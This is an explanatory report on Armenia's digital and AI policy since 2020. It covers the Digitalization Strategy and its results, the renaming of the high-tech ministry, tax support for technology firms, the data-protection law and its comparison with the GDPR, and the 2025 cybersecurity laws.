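# Armenia's digital and AI policy since 2020: the Digitalization Strategy, the high-tech ministry, tax support, data law and the drafting of an AI strategy

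## The Digitalization Strategy 2021–2025 and the ministry responsible for it

Armenia is a country of about three million people in the South Caucasus. Since 2020 its government has tried to move public services online, help technology firms grow and, more recently, attract data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work falls to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry and Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019 and was called the Ministry of High-Tech Industry until August 2026.

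Armenia takes two economic blocs into account when it writes its digital rules. It belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), which Russia leads, and in 2025 it passed a law to start the process of joining the European Union. The cabinet that took office after the June 2026 elections promises in its *Programme of the Government of the Republic of Armenia for 2026-2031* (2026) to bring the country into line with EU criteria and to work for the free movement of goods, services, money and labour within the EAEU.

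A good deal of Armenian digital policy exists only on paper, and it matters which kind of paper:

- A concept is a policy paper that sets out an approach before anyone writes a strategy or a law. It creates no legal duties. A typical draft is e-draft.am's *Հայեցակարգ Ռազմավարական կառավարման համակարգի արդիականացման վերաբերյալ*, on strategic management in government, whose drafters leave the actual changes to a later government decision.
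- A government strategy has more force, because the cabinet approves it by formal decision. It gives ministries tasks and deadlines, but companies and citizens get no new duties from it.
- A government programme is the five-year plan of a whole cabinet. Parliament approves it after an election, and the cabinet then adopts an action plan to carry it out.
- A law needs a vote in parliament and the president's signature, and it binds everyone. Many laws also need secondary acts, the detailed rules that the government issues afterwards, before they work in practice.

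### The ministry and the bodies around it

The ministry is responsible for digitalization, communications, high technology and the military industry. Hakob Arshakyan was minister in 2020 and still held the post when the cabinet approved the Digitalization Strategy in February 2021. Vahagn Khachaturyan (2021–2022), now the country's president, and Robert Khachatryan (2022–2023) followed him. Mkhitar Hayrapetyan then served until 3 August 2026, when the president appointed Davit Tadevosyan by decree (Aravot, *Դավիթ Թադևոսյանը՝ բարձր տեխնոլոգիական արդյունաբերության նախարար*, 2026).

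Digitalization is an awkward job for a single ministry because other parts of the state hold the key registers (population, property, vehicles and companies). Around 2020, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan complained that Armenia already had digital platforms that could not work with one another. According to Public Radio of Armenia, he tasked the high-tech ministry with setting interoperability standards, the common rules that let one office's system read another's data.

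The government set up a Digitization Council to involve the other ministries. It first met on 5 February 2020 under Deputy Prime Minister Tigran Avinyan. In his speech, published in EKENG's *Digitization Council Holds First Meeting in Government*, Avinyan gave the Council three tasks: to discuss strategies and concepts, align digital policies, and coordinate work with international organisations. He also said that some agencies had already used elements of AI. By July, Pashinyan himself was chairing the Council.

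The Information Systems Management Board also follows the strategy's progress. Its secretary, Nerses Yeritsyan, reported on it to the prime minister at a consultation covered by Armenpress, the state news agency. The Information Systems Agency of Armenia (ISAA) does most of the technical work, building and coordinating the state's digital platforms. The US International Trade Administration's *Armenia Country Commercial Guide* describes ISAA as central to carrying out the strategy. But the Ministry of Internal Affairs, rather than the high-tech ministry, handles part of the identity system. In April 2025 it awarded a large contract for identity infrastructure to a consortium led by the French company IDEMIA.

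Sources differ on who was in charge. *Digital Connectivity*, a thematic paper by UN Armenia, treats the ministry as primarily responsible for digitalization. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator entry *Armenia Digital Agenda* (2025) puts the Digitization Council in charge of developing and implementing the strategy.

### From draft to decision

In November 2017, an earlier government was working on a predecessor to the plan, a strategy titled *Armenia Digital Agenda* (2017) that was to run until 2030. The OECD entry still uses that title, although its summary matches the announcement of the 2021 strategy almost word for word.

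Arshakyan and his deputy Armen Abroyan presented the new strategy's objectives and indicators at the Council's first meeting. A fuller draft came before the Council on 20 July 2020. It then covered 2020–2025 in two stages, the first ending in 2021. Pashinyan sent it back for changes. The Prime Minister of Armenia's *Digitalization is a revolutionary process* (2020) records that he wanted the strategy to include clear political goals and "visible benchmarks" as well as technical standards, so that the public could see what the government proposed to achieve.

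The cabinet approved the Digitalization Strategy 2021–2025 on 11 February 2021 as decision 183-L, together with a plan of measures and result indicators. Sardarabad's *Armenia to go digital as government approves new strategy* (2021) lists the government's announced aims: better public services, a more efficient and transparent administration, broadband, a more competitive private sector and a workforce with digital skills.

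The most detailed outline comes from Asryan (2023), in *Հայաստանի տնտեսության թվայնացման գործընթացը պետական ռազմավարության համատեքստում*, an article in a Yerevan State University journal. The strategy has three directions: the state, the economy and society. For the economy the government planned five groups of measures:

- campaigns to make private firms aware of digital technology
- a programme to encourage its use
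- a review of the law on digital business
- the removal of obstacles to e-commerce
- the digitalization of industry

The programme for small firms offered standard software for accounting, staff and stock management on a state cloud, free or at a reduced price. The strategy treats cybersecurity, data policy, infrastructure, digital skills and the legal framework as basic conditions for all three directions.

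AI appears in neither Asryan's list of directions and conditions nor the government's announced aims. The OECD navigator still lists the strategy among AI policy initiatives, which probably overstates its relevance to AI. The strategy could support AI only indirectly, through orderly data, a state cloud and rules for exchanging records.

Arshakyan presented the strategy's targets to the cabinet when it was approved, ra.am reported. Armenia was to rise more than forty places in the UN's e-government ranking in about four years, and people would no longer have to carry certificates from one public office to another.

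### Results

The fullest record of the strategy's implementation is a table by Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, *Տեղեկանք* ("information note"), from early 2026. It lists eleven measures for 2022–2025 that the ministry had not completed or had completed only in part, with reasons and new dates. The highest-numbered is 19, so more than half of the plan's first nineteen measures were unfinished when the strategy ended. Many had made fair progress, and the table below compares them with Arshakyan's targets.

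| Target for 2025 | Evidence by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top 25 in the UN e-government ranking, from 67th | 64th in 2022 and 48th in 2024 (UN Armenia) |
| Internet access, above all in rural areas, from 40% to 80% | No figure on the same measure; 77% of the whole population used the internet in 2022 (UN Armenia) |
| About 300 state and local services in digital form | No total; one service on the new central site fully meets the ministry's standards |
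| About 150 licences and permits online | No total |
| Fully digital construction permits | A permit site, e-permits.am, is running; no finding on whether the whole process is digital |
| A national centre of excellence for cybersecurity | Not created; a new regulator is to take over its functions |
| No requests for documents that another office already holds | The principle became law in December 2025; rules for the data exchange were still in draft |

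The ranking is the only target with an outside measurement. Armenia's rise of sixteen places in two years is real progress, but the country was still far from the top 25 a year before the deadline. The UN index combines online services, telecommunications and human capital, so it is only a rough measure of one strategy. UN Armenia partly credits the rise to a cybersecurity centre of excellence, but according to the ministry no such centre existed. The state did set up a national computer incident response team in September 2023. Three laws of 4 December 2025 cover cybersecurity, public information and a regulator, and one of them gives that regulator the functions planned for the centre.

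Public services best show how far the work got. The central site, hartak.am, describes public services in Armenian and English and guides users step by step through twelve "life events", such as having a child. But when the ministry wrote its list, only one digital service on the site, the sale and purchase of a car, fully met its standards. The ministry promised services related to the birth of a child for 2026 and had finished preparatory research on seven other life events.

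Armenians can also use older sites for taxes, property registration, company registration, construction permits and public procurement, according to UN Armenia. These sites are useful, but they are separate, which is much what Pashinyan complained about in 2020. Connecting them was the harder part of what the strategy promised.

The ministry has published a design for this, with four shared layers: electronic identification, delivery channels, integration and infrastructure. In practice a person would log in once, apply through a common site, and leave it to the responsible office to fetch the necessary records from whichever register holds them. The parts are at different stages:

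- For identification, the state launched the YesEm platform (the name means "I am") in 2024. Rules for accrediting electronic-signature providers followed in 2025, and a company named My ID won accreditation on 9 December of that year. A draft law on electronic identification and trust services was still to come in 2026.
- For integration, the law on public information introduced the principle that the state asks for a piece of data only once. The decision that would create the exchange layer itself was a draft in early 2026.
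- For infrastructure, the cabinet adopted a "cloud first" policy in 2024, and official websites were to move to the cloud by 1 June 2026. A national catalogue of state data is running, while ministries were still mapping and classifying what they collect.

Much of the delay arose because the strategy came before the law needed to carry out part of it. The ministry could build a login platform and a website under the strategy alone, but it needed a law to make other offices share data by common rules. Parliament passed that law less than four weeks before the strategy expired. The three December laws together call for 34 secondary acts, seven of which had gone out for comment by early 2026.

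The rules have also shifted toward the EU's. In 2023 Asryan still described a common electronic space with the EAEU as one of Armenia's primary tasks, but the ministry is now aligning its identification law with the EU's regulation on digital identity.

The record is thinner on skills and private firms. Under "digital skills" the ministry reports only cybersecurity events, including a school competition that drew 1,849 pupils from 230 schools. These events address only a small part of the problem. UN Armenia reports that 55 per cent of men but only 35 per cent of women have basic digital skills, and that rural areas lag far behind towns in both skills and internet access. For companies, UN Armenia found the strategy fragmented, without specific targets or a detailed plan, which is a criticism of its design rather than its implementation by the ministry. Asryan also cited slow bureaucracy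 and too little investment as obstacles, and proposed a special unit for the digital economy inside the ministry.

After the Council's first two years, Pashinyan called for an assessment with "clear indicators" of how far digitalization had come and ordered a statistical analysis of existing services, Armenpress reported. In December 2024 he reviewed the work of 2022–2024 and admitted that "significant problems" remained in both central and local government services, according to the Prime Minister of Armenia's *The work done in the field of digitalization* (2024). The ministry's list of early 2026 is its own account of the tasks it had to carry out. The list gives no total for services or permits and no figure for rural internet access, so it is unknown whether Armenia reached those targets. Neither the list nor UN Armenia's paper evaluates the strategy as a whole.

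### After 2025

The cabinet's plans for digital services are now in a chapter of the Government Programme 2026–2031, which parliament approved on 25 August 2026. The chapter does not mention a successor to the Digitalization Strategy. The cabinet promises a five-year action plan for the whole Programme, so digital services may proceed under that plan instead. The draft High-Tech Strategic Programme of June 2026 is about industry and does not serve as a successor.

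Much of the chapter continues the old agenda: a new system of electronic identification, one legal source for each kind of data, and no repeated requests to citizens. It is more specific about what must be in place first, listing ten groups of databases that the government will create or bring up to a common standard, including registers of people, companies, addresses, real estate and vehicles. Ten information systems are then to use these databases, in areas such as border control, tax, health, education and the courts. One of the systems would assess people's social needs using "social scoring tools", which the government does not explain.

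Security gets more attention than before. The cabinet wants a public-sector security operations centre that independent auditors would certify, and it wants every state system tested before launch and while it runs.

The chapter has fewer numbers than Arshakyan gave in 2021. The cabinet promises to provide the key public services fully digitally through hartak.am, with at least 300,000 unique visitors a year, or roughly one for every ten inhabitants. Visitor numbers are a weak measure, because a person who looks up an office's opening hours counts as much as one who completes an application. The chapter's other measure, a continuous rise in citizens' satisfaction, may be better, and the cabinet plans a feedback system across all services to track it. However, the chapter gives no starting level or target for satisfaction.

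AI was not among the aims published in 2021, but it is now a principle of administration. The cabinet wants officials to consider it "first and foremost" when looking for a solution to an administrative task. Ministries are to share a secure environment for AI tools instead of each building their own. Legal, ethical and technical rules are to follow, with human control as one of their principles. The Programme also sets a target for national computing capacity equivalent to at least 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run.

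### The new name

A draft of the renaming dates from May 2026, before the elections, and the minister changed after them. Pashinyan introduced Tadevosyan to the ministry's staff on 4 August and spoke mostly about AI, according to Syuniac Yerkir's *Վարչապետ Փաշինյանը ԲՏԱՆ աշխատակազմին է ներկայացրել նորանշանակ նախարար Դավիթ Թադևոսյանին*. He named new computing centres as the past year's achievement. He also said the government should follow the global debate on technology and jobs, and do everything to ensure that new technology makes it easier for people to work and earn.

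Officials gave two different reasons for the new name. Gevorg Mantashyan, the acting first deputy minister, said in ARKA's *Armenia is set to rename three ministries* (2026) that global competition in AI, semiconductors and infrastructure is growing, and that the name is part of how Armenia presents itself. In Armenpress' *National Assembly considers renaming three ministries* (2026), Justice Minister Srbuhi Galyan, who put the bill to parliament, pointed to work already under way, namely a draft concept on AI in public administration and a pilot programme to give researchers and companies access to computing power.

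Parliament passed the package on 27 August by 64 votes to 26, as Armenpress' *Three ministries to be renamed as National Assembly adopts bill in full* (2026) and Times.am's *Արհեստական բանականություն, բարեկեցություն, միջազգային առևտուր․ նախարարությունների անվանափոխությունն ուժի մեջ է մտել* (2026) reported. The package also added "wellbeing" to the labour ministry's name and "international trade" to the foreign ministry's. President Khachaturyan, a former high-tech minister, signed it, and the new names were in force by 31 August.

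The effect on the ministry's legal powers is less clear. Galyan told parliament that the package reviewed the three ministries' functions, and Times.am wrote of new functions as well as new names, but neither report identifies a new function for the high-tech ministry. Galyan's argument suggests that little changed, since she said AI policy was already the ministry's responsibility and the bill would reflect that "in the ministry's name as well".

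## Tax incentives and state support for technology firms

The ministry is also responsible for helping technology firms grow. Since 2015 the state has done much of this through lower taxes, at first for small start-ups and, since January 2025, for technology firms of any size. The current support is due to run until the end of 2031, although parliament rewrote much of it in May 2026.

### The start-up certificates

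The earlier scheme rested on a law of December 2014, the Republic of Armenia's *On State Support to the Information Technologies Sector* (2014). A new firm could apply for a certificate if it met four conditions:

- it did only IT work, such as writing software, processing data or hosting websites
- it had no more than 30 employees
- it was neither a subsidiary nor the product of another firm's reorganisation
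- it applied within three months of registering

A five-member commission, including two members from industry associations, had 30 days to decide whether to certify a firm. Certified firms paid no profit tax, and their employees paid income tax at 10 per cent. The ordinary income tax rate is now 20 per cent.

Much of the law seems designed to stop established companies from moving their work into new shell companies. Certified firms could not sell their output to other Armenian IT companies, and a firm that broke the rules had to repay the tax it had saved, with penalties. But the limit of 30 employees applied for as long as the certificate lasted, so a successful start-up had a reason to stop hiring once it reached the limit.

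More than 2,300 start-ups received the tax privileges between 2015 and November 2022, according to Armenpress' *Armenia extends tax privilege for tech startups*. Parliament extended the privileges by a year in December 2022. Hakob Arshakyan, the former minister who was by then deputy speaker, credited the law with bringing hundreds of new companies into the sector. He may be right, but the number of beneficiaries does not show how many would have started without the privileges.

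The low rates appear to have lasted until the new law took effect in January 2025. In ARKA's *New tax breaks for IT sector in Armenia*, a lawyer named Khachatryan said the rates had caused complications and the government replaced them after long talks between ministries. Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, then the minister, said the change was also meant to extend support to high-tech industry, because earlier support had gone mainly to software and data processing.

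Armenpress' *Government allocated 6,5 billion AMD for high-tech sector in 2024* reported that the government also gave the sector AMD 6.5 billion in direct support that year. The programme that provided the money ended on 31 March 2025.

### The December 2024 package

Parliament passed the law "On State Support for the High-Tech Sector" and the linked Tax Code amendments on 4 December 2024, by 89 votes to none with five abstentions. The October draft would have refunded all the income tax on a new employee to firms with up to 30 staff, and half of it to larger firms. The Ministry of High-Tech Industry then dropped the distinction by size, as it explained in *The law aims to develop the entire economy through high-tech*, and set the refund at 60 per cent for all firms, so that firms were no longer penalised for growing, as they had been under the old scheme.

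A firm can claim refunds only if at least 90 per cent of its sales in the quarter come from activities on a government list. The table gives the rules in force since May 2026. It draws on the legal texts in *Legal Update* (2024) and *Legal Update* (2026), two digests by the Yerevan law firm Legelata.

| Support | Rate | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover tax | 1% of sales | Small firms on this simplified tax, for income from listed activities |
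| New employees | 60% of income tax on the salary, paid to the employer for three years | No job with a high-tech employer in the four years before the year of hiring; hired after 31 December 2024 |
| Foreign staff | 60% of income tax on the salary, passed on to the employee | No work or wage tax in Armenia before 1 March 2022 |
| Training | 50% of income tax on the salary, paid to the employer | Professional staff who have completed retraining |
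| Extra salary deduction | 200% of salaries, taken off taxable profit | Professional staff of high-tech firms, or staff on certified R&D in any firm |
| R&D staff | 10% income tax instead of 20% | Professional work on certified R&D |
| R&D equipment | Write-off in as little as one year | Equipment for certified R&D, but not buildings |

The turnover-tax rate and the refunds end on 31 December 2031. The ministry describes the whole package as lasting seven years, so the other reliefs would end then too.

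Turnover tax is a tax on sales that small firms can pay instead of profit tax. The ministry presented the 1 per cent rate as a cut from 2 per cent. But business customers cannot deduct payments to a firm on this rate for high-tech work from their own taxable profit, so the rate is probably worth most to firms that sell abroad. Firms on turnover tax also lose the refunds after three calendar years, not counting the year they started, unless they move to the general tax system.

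The salary deduction comes on top of the ordinary deduction of salaries as a cost, but it cannot exceed half of the firm's taxable profit. A firm reaches that limit once its qualifying salaries are more than a quarter of its profit. Most software companies would reach it, so in practice the deduction halves their profit tax. Only firms that earn at least 90 per cent of their income from R&D are exempt from the limit.

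### Changes in 2026

Babken Tunyan, deputy chair of parliament's economic committee, praised the package for its long-term predictability and presented amendments to it seventeen months later.

The main problem was the refund for foreign staff, which went to employers in 2025. From January 2026, the employees were to apply for it themselves. Tunyan said in ARKA's *Armenia Wants to Maintain Employer Support for Migrant Labor* (2026) that this change had caused technical problems within months. Employers now apply again but must pass the money on to the employees within five working days.

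Parliament also widened the definition of a new employee. It originally covered only people who had never worked in the sector, but now also includes those who return after a long enough gap. Branches of foreign companies can now apply, and people on freelance contracts no longer count.

It is less clear whether the overall limit still applies. EY's *Adoption of Law on State Support for the High-Tech Sector* describes it as half of the income tax on all of a firm's staff. The government's detailed rules of April 2025 included the limit, but the rewritten article does not, and the cabinet had two months to bring the rules into line with the article.

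More changes are likely. MPs had proposed ending the training support, but the cabinet asked them to keep it. In its written opinion on the bill, the cabinet also asked them to defer several other provisions to a larger package. It also wanted to keep the 2014 law, which parliament had voted at first reading to repeal.

The claims process is a fairly good example of the data sharing promised in the Digitalization Strategy. Under government decision N450-N, a company's representative logs in through YesEm, the state's identification platform. The system then fetches the firm's records from the company register and the tax authority, checks that the firm owes no more than AMD 100,000 in tax, identifies the eligible employees and calculates the refund. The firm only has to confirm the amount, but it must do so every quarter and cannot claim later for a quarter it has missed.

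### How work counts as R&D

A firm gets the R&D reliefs only if an expert commission accepts its work as R&D. The government set up the commission by decision N195-N of 13 February 2025 and amended its rules on 6 March. According to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *A New Step Towards a Knowledge-Based Economy*, the commission has six unpaid members. The head of the state Higher Education and Science Committee chairs it, and the others come from the high-tech, economy and finance ministries, the tax authority and the National Academy of Sciences.

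The commission applies the 2015 edition of the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for measuring R&D. A project must meet all five of the manual's criteria: novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Building an ordinary online shop for a client would not qualify, because there is no doubt that it can be done.

The education minister approves the commission's conclusions. The commission meets in closed session and may take up to 365 days to review an application. Firms that applied in April 2025, the first month, could have the reliefs backdated as far as 1 January. If the state later revokes an approval, it recalculates the firm's taxes under the ordinary rules. The scheme excludes state-funded applied research, and a separate council assesses military projects.

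### An illustration

A hypothetical software firm has annual revenue of AMD 100 million (about $273,000). Its five employees each earn AMD 12 million a year, so its payroll is AMD 60 million. Other costs are AMD 10 million, which leaves a profit of AMD 30 million. One employee does certified R&D, another is new to the sector, and the other three have worked there for years. The example assumes a profit tax of 18 per cent and leaves out VAT, social contributions and any tax on the refund.

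| AMD million a year | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | 5.40 | 2.70 |
| Income tax, three long-serving staff | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Income tax, R&D employee | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Income tax, new employee, after the refund | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| Total | 17.40 | 12.06 |

The extra deduction would be AMD 120 million, but it is capped at half the profit, or AMD 15 million. The total bill falls by about 31 per cent. The firm keeps AMD 4.14 million of the saving, and the R&D employee takes home the other AMD 1.2 million unless the firm adjusts the salary.

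The firm might do better to pay turnover tax, which would come to AMD 1 million instead of the AMD 2.7 million in profit tax. A start-up news channel on TGStat gives the ceiling for turnover tax as AMD 115 million in annual sales.

If an R&D employee is also new to the sector, the state still calculates the refund as if the employee paid the ordinary 20 per cent tax. The firm therefore gets back 12 per cent of the salary, although the actual tax is only 10 per cent, and the state would pay out AMD 240,000 more than it collected. The cabinet proposed this formula in 2026, citing the development of R&D.

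### What the support has cost and achieved

The state paid firms AMD 8.76 billion (about $24 million) under the law in 2025, according to ARKA's *Strategy for development of high technologies will be approved in Armenia* (2026). This was about a third more than direct support in 2024. The ministry gave a single total for foreign staff, new employees and retraining, so the total does not show which type of support firms used most.

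The expected cost was much higher. Hayrapetyan valued the package at over AMD 29 billion, and Mgdesyan (2024), in *Armenia Passes Law for Large-Scale Support of the Tech Sector*, reported more than $80 million a year, roughly the same sum. But that estimate covers the tax cuts as well as the refunds, so it is not possible to tell from the refunds alone whether firms have used the package less than the government expected.

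It is hard to say how much the incentives have helped the sector. Many Russian technology firms and workers moved to Armenia after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the new law cannot have attracted them because it took effect almost three years later. The start-up certificates may have helped a little, since newcomers could found a company and apply, but relocated firms that opened subsidiaries did not qualify.

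The new package is open to relocated companies and subsidiaries, and its cut-off date for foreign staff falls days after the invasion. A programmer who moved to Yerevan in the summer of 2022 and has worked there since can therefore still count as a "labour migrant", unless they also hold Armenian citizenship. So part of the money may help to keep people who had already come rather than attract new workers. That could be worth paying for, but the published total does not separate the two.

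Support for new employees is better targeted because it covers only people hired since 2025, but firms may still claim it for people they would have hired anyway. In *Armenia's Long-Awaited High-Tech Strategy Takes Shape*, an article in the magazine EVN Report, Toroyan (2026) writes that the sector has sometimes grown more through outside shocks than by design. She has also written that a global slowdown in venture capital, the effects of the war and the rise of AI are changing its labour market. Because of these other influences, a rise or fall in tech jobs since 2025 would be weak evidence of the tax rules' effect.

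Practising lawyers writing in Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) are more enthusiastic, calling the regime "one of the most competitive for technology businesses anywhere in the region". They assess how attractive the rules are to an investor but do not address what the state gets in return.

### The draft High-Tech Strategic Programme

The government committed itself to seven years of support for the technology industry while the strategy for the sector was still at an early stage. This reversed the order it had followed with the Digitalization Strategy, which it wrote before it had the necessary law.

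Work on the strategy began in 2024. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, helped run a workshop in Yerevan where more than 65 participants outlined it. A programme funded by USAID, the American aid agency, then paid for the drafting. The Armenian firm Ameria won the AMD 93.8 million contract, with Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research among its partners.

When USAID ended its programme on 26 February 2025, Ameria had only defined the high-tech sector, the first of six stages in drafting a strategy for it. In May the cabinet agreed to pay AMD 84.42 million for the other five stages. This decision funded the drafting but did not adopt a strategy, so the headline of ARKA's *Armenian government approves strategic program for development of high-tech sector* (2025) is misleading.

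The ministry published the draft, which covers 2026–2033, in June 2026. It defines high technology as four groups of activity: high-tech manufacturing, IT services, telecommunications, and R&D. Manufacturing is a broad group that includes chemicals, medicines, electronics and machinery. The draft then names six priority areas:

- artificial intelligence
- data science and machine learning
- software development
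- bioengineering and medical technology
- advanced engineering
- sustainable technologies

There are 21 goals and 54 actions, and the fairly new Armenian Innovation Foundation would help design and monitor some of the main measures.

Toroyan welcomes the definition and the attempt to choose priorities, but she finds that the actions cover nearly everything a technology sector might need, from laboratories to venture funding, without a clear order or any explanation of how one step makes the next possible.

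She also argues that the draft does much more to help firms develop technology than to help them find customers. It includes export support and offices in foreign technology hubs, but little that would make the Armenian state an early buyer. She suggests public procurement of new products and pilot contracts with public agencies. This matters most for products that take years to develop, since a first customer provides income and proof that the product works.

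She also objects that many of the actions suit companies that already do research, while most of the sector consists of IT services, small young firms and individual entrepreneurs. These businesses often struggle with sales and management, or with moving from outsourcing to their own products. She proposes a separate track for them, which seems sensible given how few firms could use a prototyping laboratory.

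The ministry had planned to get the programme approved in the first half of 2026. The programme was still a draft in late June, and it is unclear whether the cabinet has adopted it since.

Some of the draft's ideas have reached the Government Programme 2026–2031 anyway. In the innovation chapter, the Government of Armenia promises a national laboratory for two fields with the same names as the draft's two groups of priority areas. It also partly addresses Toroyan's point about demand by promising "first-buyer mechanisms" for new products, long-term state purchases of defence technology, and at least 80 research or development projects to solve problems raised by state agencies. It does not explain how the first-buyer mechanisms would work or how much the state would buy.

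The chapter has firmer targets than the one on digital services. It calls for science funding to reach 1 per cent of GDP and for at least 30 university start-ups to receive finance. The government wants at least 20 Armenian high-tech products to move from prototype to serial production by 2031. It also wants annual exports of Armenian-made high-tech products to reach at least $500 million, but the chapter gives no current export figure.

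## Rules on personal data, cybersecurity and AI-generated content

Armenia has no general law on AI. Anyone who uses AI must follow a 2015 law on personal data and, in important sectors, a cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026. The only rule written specifically for AI dates from April 2026 and requires broadcasters to label AI-generated content.

### The 2015 data-protection law

Article 34 of Armenia's constitution protects personal data, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025) explains, and the Republic of Armenia's *On Protection of Personal Data* (2015) sets out the detailed rules. The law took effect on 1 July 2015, is still in force, and covers state bodies, companies and individuals. Other laws govern data in areas such as national security, banking secrecy and the fight against terrorism. The law's restrictions do not apply to journalism, literature or art.

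An organisation may use personal data only for a specified and legitimate purpose. It must collect only the data it needs and keep it accurate, and it may not use identifiable data if anonymous data would be enough.

The law also contains an early version of the "once only" principle that parliament adopted in December 2025. Since January 2019, it has barred state offices from asking people for data that the offices can get from another body through a common electronic system, although the ban could have little effect where no such system existed.

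The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the obvious comparison, since Armenia wants to bring its law into line with the EU's.

| | Armenian law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for using data | Consent, a direct basis in law, or data already public; a contract with the person counts as consent | Six grounds, including consent, contract, public tasks and an organisation's "legitimate interests" |
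| Biometric data | Consent, or a law whose purpose requires such data; advance notice to the supervisor | Special protection when the data serve to identify someone; consent or another listed exception |
| Automated decisions | No specific rule | A right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions |
| Transfers abroad | No permit for approved countries; elsewhere the supervisor must approve the contract | No permit for approved countries; elsewhere standard contract clauses are often enough |
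| Leaks | Immediate public announcement and a report to the police and the supervisor | Report to the supervisor within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely; notice to those affected if the risk is high |
| Fines | Left to other legislation | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Armenian law is stricter in some places. A bank that wants to analyse its customers' data to detect fraud cannot rely on its own legitimate interests, so it needs the customers' consent or a law that provides for the analysis. The definition of biometric data is also wider. It covers any information about a person's physical, physiological or biological characteristics, even if nobody uses it for identification, so an ordinary photograph could count.

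Transfers of personal data abroad matter for AI because many companies run their models on foreign servers. A firm may send data abroad if the person consents or if the data's original purpose requires it. If the destination is not on the supervisor's list of safe countries and no international agreement covers the transfer, the firm must submit its contract to the supervisor for approval. The supervisor has 30 days to decide and must say what to change if the safeguards are too weak.

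The biggest gap in the Armenian law concerns automated decisions. Article 16, which comes closest to covering them, bans decisions that affect a person's rights and do not follow from the purpose for which an organisation processes the data, unless the person consents or a law allows them. The ban applies whether an official or a computer makes the decision. The article does not require human review or give people a right to an explanation of how a system reached its result. The GDPR has safeguards of both kinds, although lawyers dispute how much explanation it requires. The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing, which the Armenian law does not.

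Rules on biometric data are also incomplete. In October 2026 the government had a draft decision on how organisations should process this data. The human rights group Helsinki Citizens' Assembly–Vanadzor asked the government to add safeguards and clear rules to the draft, Aravot reported.

### The agency inside the Ministry of Justice

The Personal Data Protection Agency enforces the 2015 law. It can inspect organisations, impose administrative sanctions and order them to stop processing data. By law it operates independently, but it is part of the Ministry of Justice (Orbelyan, Beglaryan and colleagues, *Doing Business In... 2026*, 2026).

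The 2015 law gives the agency's head some protection. At least five non-governmental organisations must jointly recommend candidates, the term is five years, and the grounds for dismissal are limited. But the justice minister picks the nominee from the list, the prime minister appoints the nominee, and the government decides how the agency is organised. This is a problem because ministries hold much of the country's most sensitive data, and the agency may have to order a ministry, possibly the one it belongs to, to stop using its data.

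Justice Minister Srbuhi Galyan announced a replacement on 28 October 2025, promising a body with "full functional and institutional independence" (Khalatyan, *The Simplification Paradox*). Three days later she presented the concept at a meeting with Pashinyan. The Prime Minister of Armenia (2025) linked the reform to the country's international obligations, including those under the visa liberalisation process with the EU. EU governments had endorsed an action plan for that process the same month, according to the European Commission. The plan's conditions give the government a practical reason to act, since visa-free travel would be more popular than data-protection reform.

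Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, requires supervisors to act with complete independence and take no instructions. It also gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing unless their views are considered. Creating a new supervisor would therefore meet only part of the standard, and parliament would have to amend the 2015 law to meet the rest.

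The bill moved slowly in 2026:

- On 30 June Galyan said her ministry was drafting new data-protection legislation. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Justice Ministry announces new data protection law* (2026) connected this with public concern about the registration of IMEI codes, the numbers that identify individual mobile phones.
- By mid-July the ministry had a draft that would bring Armenian law closer to EU standards and set up independent supervision, Aravot reported.
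- From 13 August to 1 September it held a public consultation on a bill for a Personal Data Protection Commission and on changes to related laws. Helsinki Citizens' Assembly–Vanadzor and partner groups asked for mandatory integrity checks on candidates for chair and members, according to Aravot.
- On 13 November Deputy Justice Minister Anna Karapetyan was still describing the commission as an initiative, in talks with Estonia's ambassador that Aravot covered.

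The old agency was therefore still the supervisor more than a year after the concept. EU4Armenia's *Support to Data Protection in Armenia* describes a one-year project the EU had meanwhile funded to help. It included draft legislation, training for 15 to 20 people and three public awareness campaigns, and was due to end in August 2026. Khalatyan sees a further difficulty in Armenia trying to catch up with the EU's digital rules while the EU is simplifying them.

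### The cybersecurity package

Parliament acted much faster on cybersecurity. The cabinet approved three bills on 14 August 2025, and parliament passed them on first reading on 2 October and held the final vote on 4 December. The law that set up the new regulator took effect on 26 December and the cybersecurity law on 4 January 2026. The third law, on public information, sets out how state bodies should organise and share their data.

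The government discussed earlier drafts of the laws with civil society in 2024 and published revised ones on 6 May 2025, according to Transparency International Armenia's *Armenia Takes Steps Toward Regulating Public Information Management and Digital Services* (2025). The main visible change was a separate law for an independent regulator. According to ARKA's *Armenia to have information systems regulator*, Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, then the high-tech minister, said the government had planned only two main laws and added the third during discussions. It is unclear how much of this change came from civil society's objections and how much from the ministry's own rethinking.

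EVN Report traces the law to the 2020 National Security Strategy, which called for a national cybersecurity centre, emergency response teams and legal protection for critical systems. The government later distanced itself from that strategy but carried out much of its cybersecurity agenda.

Armenia's law *On Cybersecurity* (2025) covers state and local bodies, and companies that run information systems in fourteen "vital sectors", including energy, transport, communications, finance, healthcare and information technology. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could threaten, for example, public health or the economy. The law also exempts systems for defence, national security and foreign relations, and those that hold state secrets.

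An organisation that suffers a serious incident must report in stages:

1. It notifies the regulator within 24 hours of learning of the incident.
2. It sends an update on severity and consequences within 72 hours of learning of it.
3. It submits a final report within a month of the update, covering causes, costs and how it will prevent a repeat.

It must also warn people who may be affected within two days. If it does not, the regulator can tell them or the public directly. An incident counts as serious if it meets any of seven conditions, such as a threat to health or major damage to users.

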